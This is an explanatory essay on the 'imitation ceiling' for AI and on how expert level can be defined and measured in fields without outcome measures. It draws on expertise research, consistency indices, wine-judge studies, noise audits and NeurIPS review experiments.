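# What Counts as Human-Expert Level in Domains Without Outcome Measures

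## The claim that imitation stops at expert level

The imitation ceiling is the idea that an AI system trained to reproduce experts' work stops improving when it reaches their level. It comes up in most discussions of how far language models can go, because these models first learn by predicting text that people wrote. If the idea is right, building a system better than the best human lawyers or critics requires some source of improvement other than their work.

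Expert level is nearly a known standard in chess. In literary criticism, ethics, strategy and much professional writing, it is unclear where expert level lies or what it would mean to exceed it, because experts disagree with one another and there is usually no outcome measure, meaning a result in the world that shows how good the work was independently of anyone's opinion of it. People on both sides of the dispute still tend to treat expert level as a known standard.

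### Imitation learning and reward signals

Imitation learning trains a system on demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers collect records of what an expert did in each situation and adjust the system until it assigns a high probability to the same action in the same situation. For a program that plays the board game Go, the situation is a position and the action is the expert's next move. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. In both cases, the usual penalty for a recorded action a* in situation s is −log π(a* | s), where π(a* | s) is the probability the system gave that action, regardless of whether the action was good. The penalty is 0.69 if the system gave the expert's move a probability of 50 per cent, 4.6 if it gave 1 per cent, and zero if it gave 100 per cent.

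Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations. The system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to get more reward. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, started with random moves and learned by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it played 4.9 million games in about three days.

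### The argument for a ceiling

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Training makes the system reproduce what experts do.
2. A perfect imitator performs exactly as well as its demonstrators.
3. Without a reward signal, nothing in the training pushes the system past them.
4. So the system improves until it reaches expert level, and stops.

The course notes *AlphaGo* state flatly that a behaviour-cloned network "can only be as good as the humans it imitates". The researchers who did most to spread the idea hedge more. Silver and colleagues wrote only that expert data "may impose a ceiling". David Silver and Richard Sutton later granted, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), that imitation reproduces many human capabilities to a competent level, but held that by itself it "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important tasks.

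Imitation training by definition aims to reproduce expert behaviour, but real systems fall short of this. According to the course notes, a cloned Go network predicts expert moves with about 57 per cent accuracy and plays at the level of a strong amateur, far below the professionals.

The step from perfect imitation to equal performance has a proof behind it. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, represent the expert as a policy π*, a rule for choosing actions, and write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π collects on average. The learner has the expert's recorded actions and no access to the reward. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they show that the learned policy π̂ satisfies

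J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 4R · D²

Here total reward runs from 0 to R, and D² (the squared Hellinger distance) measures how far the learner's behaviour over whole sequences of actions differs from the expert's. If R is 1 and D² is 0.01, the learner falls short of the expert by at most 0.04. If they behave identically, D² and the shortfall are both zero.

Foster and colleagues stress that π* is an arbitrary policy, which they do not assume to be optimal. The expert could be a mediocre critic, and a perfect copy would be equally mediocre. Two policies that behave identically collect the same average reward under every reward function, so the equality holds for poetry as well as for Go. It does not establish how good the critic was, or whether criticism has a single reward function. The inequality also limits only how far an imitator can fall *below* the expert. Concluding that imitation stops at expert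 level requires the further premise that nothing pushes the system higher.

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, rejected the claim that imitation stops at expert level in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that to predict people well enough, a network has to capture what produces their behaviour. One could then ask it what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

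Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give another reason in the online supplement to their book on AI risk, under the heading *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for years without finding the laws behind them. A system trained to predict the next position of Mars in Brahe's journal would score higher the better it worked out how planets move, so the task rewards knowing more than Brahe did. In their answer, drafted in early 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares conceded that language models looked "not quite there yet", but a later note reports signs that AI systems outperform human mathematicians in some ways.

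There is also experimental evidence against the claim. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outdo its sources. Some people who see limits in imitation now defend a narrower claim. Steven Byrnes, in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitation cannot pass on the ability to keep learning, but warns readers not to conclude that language models cannot reach superintelligence.

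Brahe's journal is unusual expert work because it records where Mars was, whereas a critic's notebook records what the critic thought. A system that gets better at predicting the notebook's next entry therefore seems to be learning more about the critic. The critic's verdicts may also reflect facts independent of the critic, as Brahe's entries reflected the position of Mars, but whether such facts exist is an old dispute in aesthetics and ethics. Applying the Brahe example to those fields requires taking a side in that dispute. Sutskever's imaginary person raises a similar problem, because if the network describes how a critic of unmatched insight would read a novel, it is hard to see how anyone would check the description.

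### Expert level as a measurement

The claim that a system stops at expert level is quantitative, so testing it requires measuring the system and the experts on the same scale. Chess uses the Elo rating, which rises when a player wins and falls when a player loses. Go programs can be rated in the same way. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of winning, so ratings predict results that actual games can refute. Silver and colleagues rated the final version of AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master, a related program that did use human data, at 4,858. By the standard Elo formula, that gap of 327 points means that Zero should win about 87 games in 100. Zero won 89 games when the two programs played a 100-game match, with far more thinking time than in the games used to calculate the ratings.

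When tasks have a score but no opponent, expert level is a position in a distribution of scores. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) placed DeepSeek-R1 about level with the 28th-percentile human expert on six AI research tasks, given 16 hours per task. Models have improved since then, but results are still usually reported this way. The comparison makes sense because the same scoring rule ranks both people and models.

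A side experiment in the AlphaGo Zero work shows the value of such a scale. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture, to predict expert moves from a database of human games. It predicted human moves more accurately than the self-taught network but played worse, and AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. The researchers could tell that the better predictor was the weaker player because games of Go have winners. Without winners, they would have had to rank the two networks by how accurately they predicted expert moves, which would have placed the weaker player first.

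Literary criticism has no outcome measure comparable to winning a game. Evaluators can count how often a system's verdicts match those of critics, or ask critics which of two essays they prefer. Both methods measure critics' opinions of the work. If a system disagrees with critics about one novel in ten, some of the disagreements may be blunders and others insights the critics lacked, but they all count as errors when evaluators measure agreement.

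### Four kinds of domain

How much trouble this causes depends on what comes back from the world once the expert has done the work.

| What comes back | Example | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome, soon | A game of chess | Who plays better, over enough games |
| An outcome, late or rarely | A radiologist's reading of a scan, which a biopsy may confirm | Whether the reading was right, in the cases that reach a biopsy |
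| A proxy only | Sales of a book | How many people bought it |
| Nothing apart from further judgement | The merit of a poem, or a moral verdict | Whether other people agree |

Radiology has a ground truth, since a tumour is either present or absent whether or not anyone observes it. But doctors mostly order biopsies after a suspicious reading, so a tumour that the radiologist missed may be discovered years later or never. Expert level is therefore well defined in radiology but hard to measure. Business and military strategy often have correct answers too, but these are even harder to observe, because a company follows one plan, sees one result, and never learns how the alternative would have gone.

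Proxies are easier to find. Silver and Sutton say there will be no shortage of "grounded" signals for training agents, meaning signals that arise from the environment itself, and their list includes sales, likes, visits and profit. The number of copies a book sells is a fact that doesn't depend on a critic's opinion. But sales measure literary quality only if better books sell more, and nobody can check that from sales figures alone. Outselling every human novelist would therefore not be enough to show that a system writes better novels.

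The line between a proxy and a judgement is less clear than it appears in the table. Silver and Sutton also count a person's report that a cake was tasty as grounded, because that person ate the cake, whereas an expert who approves the recipe has only predicted how it will turn out. For a cake, the report is nearly all there is to know about its quality. A reader's report of enjoying a poem is equally good evidence about that reader, but a critic can accept the report and still call the poem bad. With a moral verdict, it is even harder to say whose experience would count as the result.

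A single job can also span several rows. A lawyer's brief has an outcome of sorts when the court rules, but the merits of the case, the judge and opposing counsel all affect the ruling. The ruling does not show whether anyone could have put the argument better.

### Rewards made from expert judgement

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Where a program can check the answer, the reward doesn't depend on an expert's opinion. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof, a system for mathematics, started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. No such checker exists for criticism or ethics, so the reward often comes from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Sutskever explained it to Patel, developers use human judgements to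 train a reward function, which then scores the model's output automatically.

Silver and Sutton think this kind of feedback brings the ceiling back. They call it "prejudgement", because the expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, and they say that relying on it "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", because the system cannot discover strategies that the rater underappreciates. However, the limit now depends on what people can recognise, which is often better than anything they could produce. A model rewarded by critics might therefore come to write better reviews than the critics do, up to the point where they can no longer tell better from worse. Saying that a rater underappreciates a strategy also assumes that the strategy has value the rater missed. Silver and Sutton can point to heart rate and sleep as evidence of that value in health advice, but for a reading of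 a poem, someone would have to explain what the rater overlooked and how anyone else knows.

Removing human supervision from training does not provide the missing scale for measuring quality. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) claims "superhuman-level supervision" for a range of tasks, including training a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, where quality is largely a matter of judgement. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) is more guarded. Its framework tracks where supervision comes from during learning, but not how much human knowledge the pretrained model and its reference material already contain. It measures capability on "frozen external tasks" outside the learning loop. Setting such tasks is easy for chess, but anyone setting them for moral verdicts must also supply the answers.

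So the dispute involves two questions, what level the experts are at and whether imitation can carry a system past that level. Zhang and colleagues could go straight to the second because chess ratings had already established how strong the demonstrators were. Their result is good evidence that the ceiling argument can fail, but it does not transfer to criticism or ethics. In those fields, nobody can report whether an imitator has passed the experts without first saying what the experts' level is and whether that means the best of them, a typical one or all of them together. Those fields also have no equivalent of a chess rating list to identify the experts, so someone has to choose them before measuring their level.

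## How experts are identified when results cannot be checked

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to choose experts without a rating list. The project builds automated judges that assess AI systems' answers, starting with answers about the news. The reference judgements come from people, including tenured scholars who study the subject and journalists who have covered one beat for decades. Candidates for the expert panels also work through practice cases, and the organisers assess how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is, not whether their answers match the organisers' own.

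Tenure, long service and careful reasoning are all reasonable things to look for in an expert. It is much harder to tell whether the people who meet these criteria have the best judgement, because that would require a separate way to recognise good judgement.

### The layperson's problem

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. Laypeople cannot rely on their own opinion of the subject, because they either have none or have no confidence in it. An engineer building a test of legal writing or literary judgement is often in the same position.

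Goldman defines experts as people who hold more true beliefs and fewer false ones about their subject than the vast majority of people, know a substantial amount in absolute terms, and have the skill to reach true answers to new questions. He also allows a weaker sense, which covers anyone who knows the evidence and arguments in a field and what its prominent members make of them. Two scholars who disagree about every important question can both be experts in the weak sense, even if one is largely wrong and only the other is an expert in the strong sense. In literary criticism, an examiner can test only weak expertise. With a few questions, the examiner can find out whether a candidate has read *Middlemarch* and the main essays on it, but not whether the candidate is right about how good the novel is.

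Defining experts by their social role does not remove the need to check results. Thomas Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* discusses accounts that define an expert as someone able to help laypeople cognitively. Helping implies success, so somebody still has to know whether the layperson ended up better informed.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of bias, and past track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. In 2000, only people with special knowledge could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check by looking up that day. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something other people don't. Experts who have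 proved themselves this way can then train and vouch for others, so a few good track records can support trust in a whole profession.

A layperson can never check a critic's verdict that a novel is great. Criticism and ethics therefore have to rely on Goldman's kinds of evidence other than track records. Those kinds normally get much of their weight from verified experts, which these fields lack.

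### Credentials and the opinion of peers

A degree or professional licence shows that established members of a field were satisfied with someone. Goldman assumes that they are satisfied when the trainee has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and accepts what they consider the basic facts, so he treats credentials as a form of agreement with the certifiers. In surgery, the certifiers' own competence can eventually be judged by their patients' outcomes. A doctorate in literature is good evidence of training and wide reading, but it rests on the judgement of scholars whose own doctorates rested on the judgement of earlier scholars. Credentials can mislead even in fields with outcomes. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found little scientific support for much of the expertise that mental health professionals claimed, despite the profession's emphasis on credentials.

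Another approach is to ask people in the field whom they regard as the best judges. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that some definitions of expertise rest on this kind of reputation and confidence. Peers see things that outsiders miss, such as who has read the manuscripts. But ten nominations are stronger evidence than one only if the nominators formed their opinions at least partly independently, as Goldman shows using probability theory.

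Let H be some claim. The evidence that expert X's belief provides for H is the ratio

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If an expert X believes a hypothesis H with probability 0.8 when it is true and 0.2 when it is false, learning that X believes H should multiply a listener's odds on H by 0.8/0.2, or four. A second expert, Y, who is equally accurate and reached the same opinion independently, multiplies the odds by four again, for a total of sixteen. But if Y goes along with X nine times in ten, whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9, or one, and the total stays at four. Goldman calls such a Y a non-discriminating reflector of X.

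The same calculation applies if H is the claim that a certain critic has good judgement. If twenty colleagues learned of that critic's reputation from the same review pages, their nominations together may carry little more weight than one. Goldman thinks such shared influence is widespread among people in the same field. A nomination survey therefore shows whom a field esteems, but its value as evidence of good judgement depends on where that esteem came from, which a count of nominations does not record.

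Evidence of bias is easier to collect. Goldman cites a comparison of published research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. An evaluator can use the same kind of information to exclude a reviewer who is a friend of the author. Such evidence is a reason to distrust some candidates, but it is little help in judging how good the others are.

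### Success in argument

Suppose two critics debate whether a late Shakespeare play is a failure, in front of someone who hasn't read it. One answers every point, while the other repeatedly has no answer. Goldman says the listener may take this as a sign, though an inconclusive one, that the first critic knows more. He puts far less trust in speed and polish, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can appear better informed than they are.

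The listener infers greater expertise from the performance, and then infers from that expertise a better chance of being right. The first inference works about as well in criticism as elsewhere, since a critic who can answer every objection has probably read more and thought about the subject for longer. The second requires some reason to believe that knowledge of the field leads people to true conclusions. Larrick and Feiler's example is an astrologer who reasons consistently, and perhaps eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour. Such an astrologer would beat most beginners in a debate about horoscopes, but the predictions in the example bear no relation to what happens.

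### When practice produces skill

Recruiters rely on years of practice partly because they are easy to read off a CV, but whether those years produced any skill depends on the kind of work. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied how firefighters and intensive-care staff make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they tried to reconcile their views and largely succeeded. They concluded that to judge how good an expert's intuition is likely to be, one has to consider how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had the opportunity to learn its regularities.

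A predictable environment in this sense can still involve luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but the same cues consistently indicate the better bet. The opportunity to learn comes from long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess provides both predictability and this opportunity to learn. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that masters learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, which takes strong players about a decade of serious play.

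Shanteau (1992) had earlier reached a similar view by comparing two bodies of research that seemed to contradict each other. Decision researchers, who tended to find experts unimpressive, had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists, who were more impressed, had concentrated on static subjects such as physics. Shanteau argued that competence depends on the task as well as the person. In Goldfarb and colleagues' summary of his position, experts do best when they can break a problem into parts, check their work against a standard and get regular feedback.

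Plenty of ordinary professional work doesn't meet these conditions. In his teaching notes *Expertise*, Collins points out that recruiters and admissions officers typically don't see how their choices perform, and that judges get no rapid feedback on their parole decisions. He also asks how many mergers with clear feedback a manager will get to learn from in a career. Grand strategy has the same problem, since comparable cases are rare. Smaller, more repetitive business decisions may meet the conditions. For example, a shopkeeper who changes a price can see within days what happens to sales.

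Some professional writers can check their results better than others. A technical writer can watch people try to follow an instruction manual, and a copywriter can compare the responses to two advertisements, but someone who writes policy reports may learn little beyond whether the client was pleased.

Critics get a lot of feedback, but nearly all of it is other people's reactions. After thirty years, a reviewer has learned which judgements editors will print and colleagues will respect, and can probably predict how both will receive a new book. This is a real skill, learned from a fairly regular environment. It is also skill at judging books if those reactions reflect how good the books are, but that is in doubt. Ethics has a further problem, because philosophers dispute whether there are moral facts to learn from experience.

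Goldfarb and colleagues use the same conditions to defend expert evaluation. They suggest that medical diagnosis, legal reasoning, intelligence analysis and the evaluation of sensitive content all arguably include tasks that meet these conditions. This is easy to accept for diagnosis, because the course of the illness often shows whether the doctor was right. For sensitive content, it is unclear what feedback there would be apart from other people's opinions.

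In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts in general are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true. The evidence on accuracy has to come from questions with checkable answers, so it doesn't directly measure how accurate critics are, but it weakens the presumption that long practice must have taught them something.

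### Measuring consistency

Researchers can measure a judge's consistency without knowing any right answers. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau took advantage of this in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argued that an expert must be able to tell different items apart and must also treat similar items alike. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, combines the two requirements in a ratio:

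CWS = variation in a judge's scores across different items / variation across repeated scores of the same item

Requiring both properties keeps a judge from scoring well by giving almost every item the same mark, which would be consistent but useless.

Suppose that two invented judges, Ames and Boyd, each score four essays out of ten, and score them again a month later.

| Essay | Ames, first and second score | Boyd, first and second score |
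|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 4 |
| 2 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 |
| 4 | 8, 8 | 5, 8 |

Ames's average scores for the four essays are 2, 5, 5 and 8, which average 5. Their squared distances from 5 add up to 18. Multiplying by two, because each average comes from two scores, and dividing by three, one less than the number of essays, gives a numerator of 12. Only essay 2 adds to the denominator, because Ames gave each of the other essays the same score both times. Its two scores are each one point from their average, so their squared distances add up to 2, and dividing by four, the number of essays, gives 0.5. Ames's CWS is 12/0.5, or 24.

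Boyd's averages are 3.5, 5, 5 and 6.5. The same steps give a numerator of 3, a denominator of 2.25 and a CWS of about 1.3. A judge who scored at random would typically get a CWS of around 1, so although Ames is responding to something in the essays, Boyd's scores show very little sign that he is.

A third judge, Cole, gives each essay one point per page. The essays are two, four, six and eight pages long, so Cole awards 2, 4, 6 and 8 on both occasions. The numerator of the ratio is 13.3 and the denominator is zero, so the index has no finite value. Cole has achieved the best possible result without reading the essays, and someone who can't judge essays independently can't tell from the scores alone that Cole is a worse judge than Ames.

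Cole's scores are perfectly reliable, meaning that they repeat, but they may have no validity, meaning that they may not track the quality of the essays. A standard result in test theory is that, if errors on different occasions are unrelated, the correlation between a judge's scores and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. If repeated scores correlate at 0.49, a single set of scores can correlate with true quality at 0.7 at most. Cole's perfect reliability removes that limit, but the actual correlation could still be zero, or negative if the longer essays are worse.

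Weiss and Shanteau accept that a high score on the CWS index does not guarantee good judgement, and they propose the index because they have nothing better. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* explains that a standard of correct answers is seldom available where experts work, which is why people need experts there. Some evidence supports the index. Weiss and Shanteau used it in two studies to distinguish experts from non-experts, and on tasks that do have right answers, such as mental arithmetic, people with higher scores also tend to be more accurate. But to show that the index identifies experts in a field without right answers, researchers must already have decided who the experts are, usually on the basis of experience or credentials alone.

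Experience and the CWS index, which scores people on how consistently they distinguish between cases, can disagree about who is an expert. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in a series of weather scenarios. In the first of their two studies, CWS scores had no relationship with flight experience, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The scores alone cannot show whether flying hours do little to improve this kind of judgement or the index fails to detect what the pilots know.

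The method also has practical difficulties. Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters in Expert Performance*, object that it requires people to judge the same controlled set of items, which is feasible in a laboratory, and that it includes no theory of when two real problems are similar enough to count as repeats. These difficulties are greater in criticism, where a reviewer can look reliable by remembering her first verdict and repeating it. A critic who rereads a novel and changes her mind will look unreliable, although many critics would say she was doing her job well.

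### The wine judges

Wine competitions avoid the problem of memory, because organisers can serve judges the same wine again without telling them. Robert Hodgson, a winery owner and retired professor of oceanography and statistics, had begun to wonder how wines like his own could win gold at one competition and do badly at others, according to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*.

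In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested the 65 to 70 judges at the California State Fair each year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines, in which the organisers had hidden three samples poured from the same bottle. A perfectly reliable judge would have given all three the same score, but Hodgson checked only whether the scores fell within a single medal group.

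About 10 per cent of the judges scored the same wine consistently. Another 10 per cent sometimes gave one sample a bronze-medal score and another sample of the same wine a gold-medal score. Judges tended to be more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked. The Los Angeles Times' *Wine judges are rather unsteady, study finds* (2009) reported that fair officials were considering changes to future competitions.

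Hodgson got these results without needing to know how good the wines were. If a wine has one level of quality, a judge who gives the same bottle both a bronze and a gold has made at least one mistake. With thirty wines to taste, earlier samples may have affected how later ones seemed, in which case the scores partly reflected the order of serving, which a medal is not meant to reward. The study covers one competition, and it doesn't show whether the judges who repeated their scores were right about the wine. They might have been following some irrelevant feature, as Cole does with page counts.

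*Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* proposes an entrance test based on the premise that an expert will give similar awards to identical wines. It calculates a judge's chance of passing by luck under looser and stricter definitions of "similar". The paper reports that few judges passed when the test was applied to results from a major competition, and that many of those who failed had vast professional experience in the industry. This could mean that they are not experts, but the paper also raises the possibility that the premise is mistaken and experts in this field cannot be expected to be so consistent.

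### Who goes into the reference group

On most accounts of expertise, inconsistency counts against a judge. Anyone who gives conflicting answers to the same question is wrong at least once, which counts against them on Goldman's truth-based definition. Larrick and Feiler cite the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who requires superior performance that the expert can reproduce, and Weiss and Shanteau make consistency one of their two conditions. A definition based purely on reputation could still admit an unreliable judge. Reliability is not enough on any of these accounts, though, and a field without outcome measures has no further test to establish that a reliable judge is an expert.

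Evidence can therefore exclude people who contradict themselves, have a stake in the verdict or don't know the material. Choosing among the rest is partly a matter of convention. Goldfarb and colleagues assemble panels that span different professional and intellectual perspectives, partly because an evaluation that seemed to represent a single viewpoint would lose credibility. When experts still disagree after a larger group has considered the case, a majority vote decides. The procedure is sensible, but a different panel could produce different reference answers, and so a different expert level for an AI system to reach.

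The same kind of choice lies behind some claims that AI systems have surpassed people. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models remove private information from documents. The researchers labelled the documents themselves, then recruited 85 people for comparison. On 48 documents, the strongest class of models scored 0.81 on average, against 0.77 for the human baseline. The participants matched 89.4 per cent of the researchers' labels for information that must always be removed, but only 47.7 per cent of the labels for information whose sensitivity depends on context. The scoring makes allowance for such context-dependent cases but still uses the researchers' labels as the standard. If the participants' judgements had been the standard, the researchers would have been scored against them.

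## What it means when experts disagree

The experts on an evaluator's panel usually give different answers. What an AI system would have to do to outperform them depends on why they differ.

Suppose two senior lawyers read the same brief, and one calls it strong while the other calls it weak. One of them may have a fact wrong, such as whether a higher court has overruled a case the brief relies on. They may have understood the question differently, with one judging whether the brief will persuade the judge and the other whether it states the law correctly. Or they may agree on the facts and the question but have different standards of quality, with one valuing brevity and the other completeness.

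### What "better" means in each case

If two lawyers disagree about whether a case has been overruled, one of them is wrong. On questions like this, doing better than the experts means being right more often, even when nobody can check. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* distinguishes predictive judgements, which aim at a true value, from evaluative ones, and points out that doctors can't verify many of their predictive judgements. A doctor who chooses one treatment never sees how the same patient would have done on the other, so a system could choose better than the doctor without anyone being able to show it for that patient.

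Two lawyers who disagree about whether a brief is "strong" may both be right if they answered different questions. A third opinion can't improve on theirs unless it's clear which question it answers. A better adviser would notice that the question has two readings, then ask which one the client meant or answer both. A system that had only learned which reading most lawyers adopt would agree with the majority more often than some of the lawyers do, without being better at law.

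When experts hold different standards, a system can do better than an expert by that expert's own standard. If a lawyer values brevity, for example, the system might apply that standard more consistently than she does or catch repetition she missed, and she could come to agree that it did better. A lawyer who values completeness would have no reason to be impressed. The system could be better than both lawyers without qualification only if there were some ground for ranking their standards, and some philosophers hold that people can disagree about matters of taste without either being at fault.

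### Splitting disagreement into parts

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, sorts disagreement by its statistical pattern. The book defines noise as unwanted variability in judgements and divides it into three parts. Level noise is the difference in general severity between judges. Stable pattern noise comes from lasting differences in how judges respond to particular kinds of case, as when a judge who is harsh overall is lenient towards white-collar criminals. Occasion noise is the variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times.

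Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, set out the book's equations, in which occasion noise forms part of a broader category of pattern noise. Written out separately, the three parts add up as squares:

system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Suppose two examiners, Dunn and Ellis, both mark the same two essays, one plain and one ornate, scoring each out of 20. They mark both again some months later.

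| Essay | Dunn, first and second mark | Ellis, first and second mark | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12, 10 | 8, 10 | 10 |
| Ornate | 10, 12 | 18, 16 | 14 |

Over both essays, Dunn's marks average 11 and Ellis's average 13. Each average is one mark from the overall average of 12, so level noise squared is 1.

If severity were the only lasting difference between Dunn and Ellis, Dunn would average one mark below the general average for each essay, which means 9 for the plain one and 13 for the ornate one. He averages 11 for both. Ellis would average 11 and 15, but averages 9 and 17. Each of these four averages differs by two marks from the one severity alone would give, so stable pattern noise squared is 4. Each individual mark is one away from that examiner's average for the essay, so occasion noise squared is 1.

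The total is 6, and system noise is its square root, about 2.4 marks. The raw marks give the same total, since the variance is 2 for the four marks on the plain essay and 10 for the four on the ornate essay, an average of 6. Adding one mark to everything Dunn awards and subtracting one from everything Ellis awards would remove the level noise but leave five-sixths of the total.

Like the CWS index, this calculation can be done without knowing the right answers. An organisation can therefore run what the book calls a noise audit, in which people who do the same job judge the same cases independently. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, an interview with Nesterak, Kahneman discussed an audit of insurance underwriters that found variability of about 55 per cent, when executives had expected about 10 per cent.

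Calculating how wrong the examiners are does require knowing the right marks. In the book's formula, mean squared error equals bias² plus noise², where bias is the average error. If the essays deserve 10 and 14, Dunn and Ellis together have no bias, and their mean squared error is 6. If the essays deserve only 7 and 11, the same marks are three too high on average, and the mean squared error is 9 + 6, or 15.

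The three parts of noise also don't correspond to the three reasons for disagreeing. Most of the noise in the example comes from Ellis's preference for the ornate essay. The fine prose may have kept him from noticing factual mistakes, he may think the instructions asked for style while Dunn thinks they asked for argument, or he may value ambition more than Dunn does. The calculated stable pattern noise is the same in all three cases.

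Under the definition, differences between experts count as noise only if they are "unwanted", so someone must first decide which ones are. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of a patient who gets different diagnoses from two doctors, at least one of whom must be wrong. But Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody would want all film reviewers to be identical. He and his colleagues mainly had in mind organisations that want to speak with one voice. An examination board is one of these, so it can reasonably treat Ellis's preference as noise. Calling it noise in literary criticism as a whole assumes that critics ought to agree.

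### Two committees, the same papers

The largest direct tests of this kind of expert disagreement come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers judge both checkable matters, such as whether a proof is correct, and matters of opinion, such as whether a result is important. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, sent about a tenth of that year's 1,678 submissions to two committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random, and each committee independently completed the full review process, including the authors' replies. The conference accepted a paper if either committee did. Cortes and Lawrence revisited the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

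*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. This time the committees did not know that the papers had been duplicated.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
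| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Acceptances the other committee would have reversed | 49% | 50.6% |

The random rate for 2021 assumes that each of the two committees accepts 22.7 per cent of papers by lottery. The chance that exactly one accepts a given paper is then 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 per cent. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but were closer to the lottery than to perfect agreement.

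The 23 per cent disagreement rate and the finding that half the accepted papers would have changed are both based on the same 203 papers. The first figure is lower because it counts all submissions, and both committees rejected most of them. The second divides the 203 by the 401 acceptances that the two committees made between them. The committees agreed even less about the top papers. They picked 29 and 25 papers for the more prestigious talks and spotlights, and only three papers were on both lists. This is discouraging for an evaluator who wants to know whether a system's work matches the best in a field, because experts found it much easier to agree on what to reject.

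Part of the disagreement came from requiring a yes or no on marginal cases. The disagreement rate fell to 16 per cent when Beygelzimer and colleagues treated two decisions as consistent if a committee had marked the case as one that could go the other way. Some authors also replied more fully to the committee that had scored them higher, which may have pushed the two decisions further apart.

The chairs then showed the senior reviewers who had handled the disputed papers what the other committee had written, and got feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. In 48 per cent of responses, the reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. Reviewers also described genuine disputes about how valuable a contribution was, which look like differences in standards. In other cases, one committee had found something the other missed, such as closely related earlier work or a flaw in a proof,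 and missing such a flaw is plainly a factual error. The survey gives no figures for how common each kind of case was, and reviewers who chose to respond may not have been typical.

Cortes and Lawrence used the scores from the whole 2014 conference to estimate how much reviewers had in common. Their model treats each score as the sum of a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, a fixed offset for the reviewer's severity, and a remainder particular to that reviewer and paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. The offset, which corresponds to level noise, has by far the smallest variance. Without it, about half of the remaining variation (1.27 out of 2.55) reflects individual reviewers' opinions. That half includes stable tastes, passing moods and mistakes, and separating them would have required reviewers to score the same paper twice.

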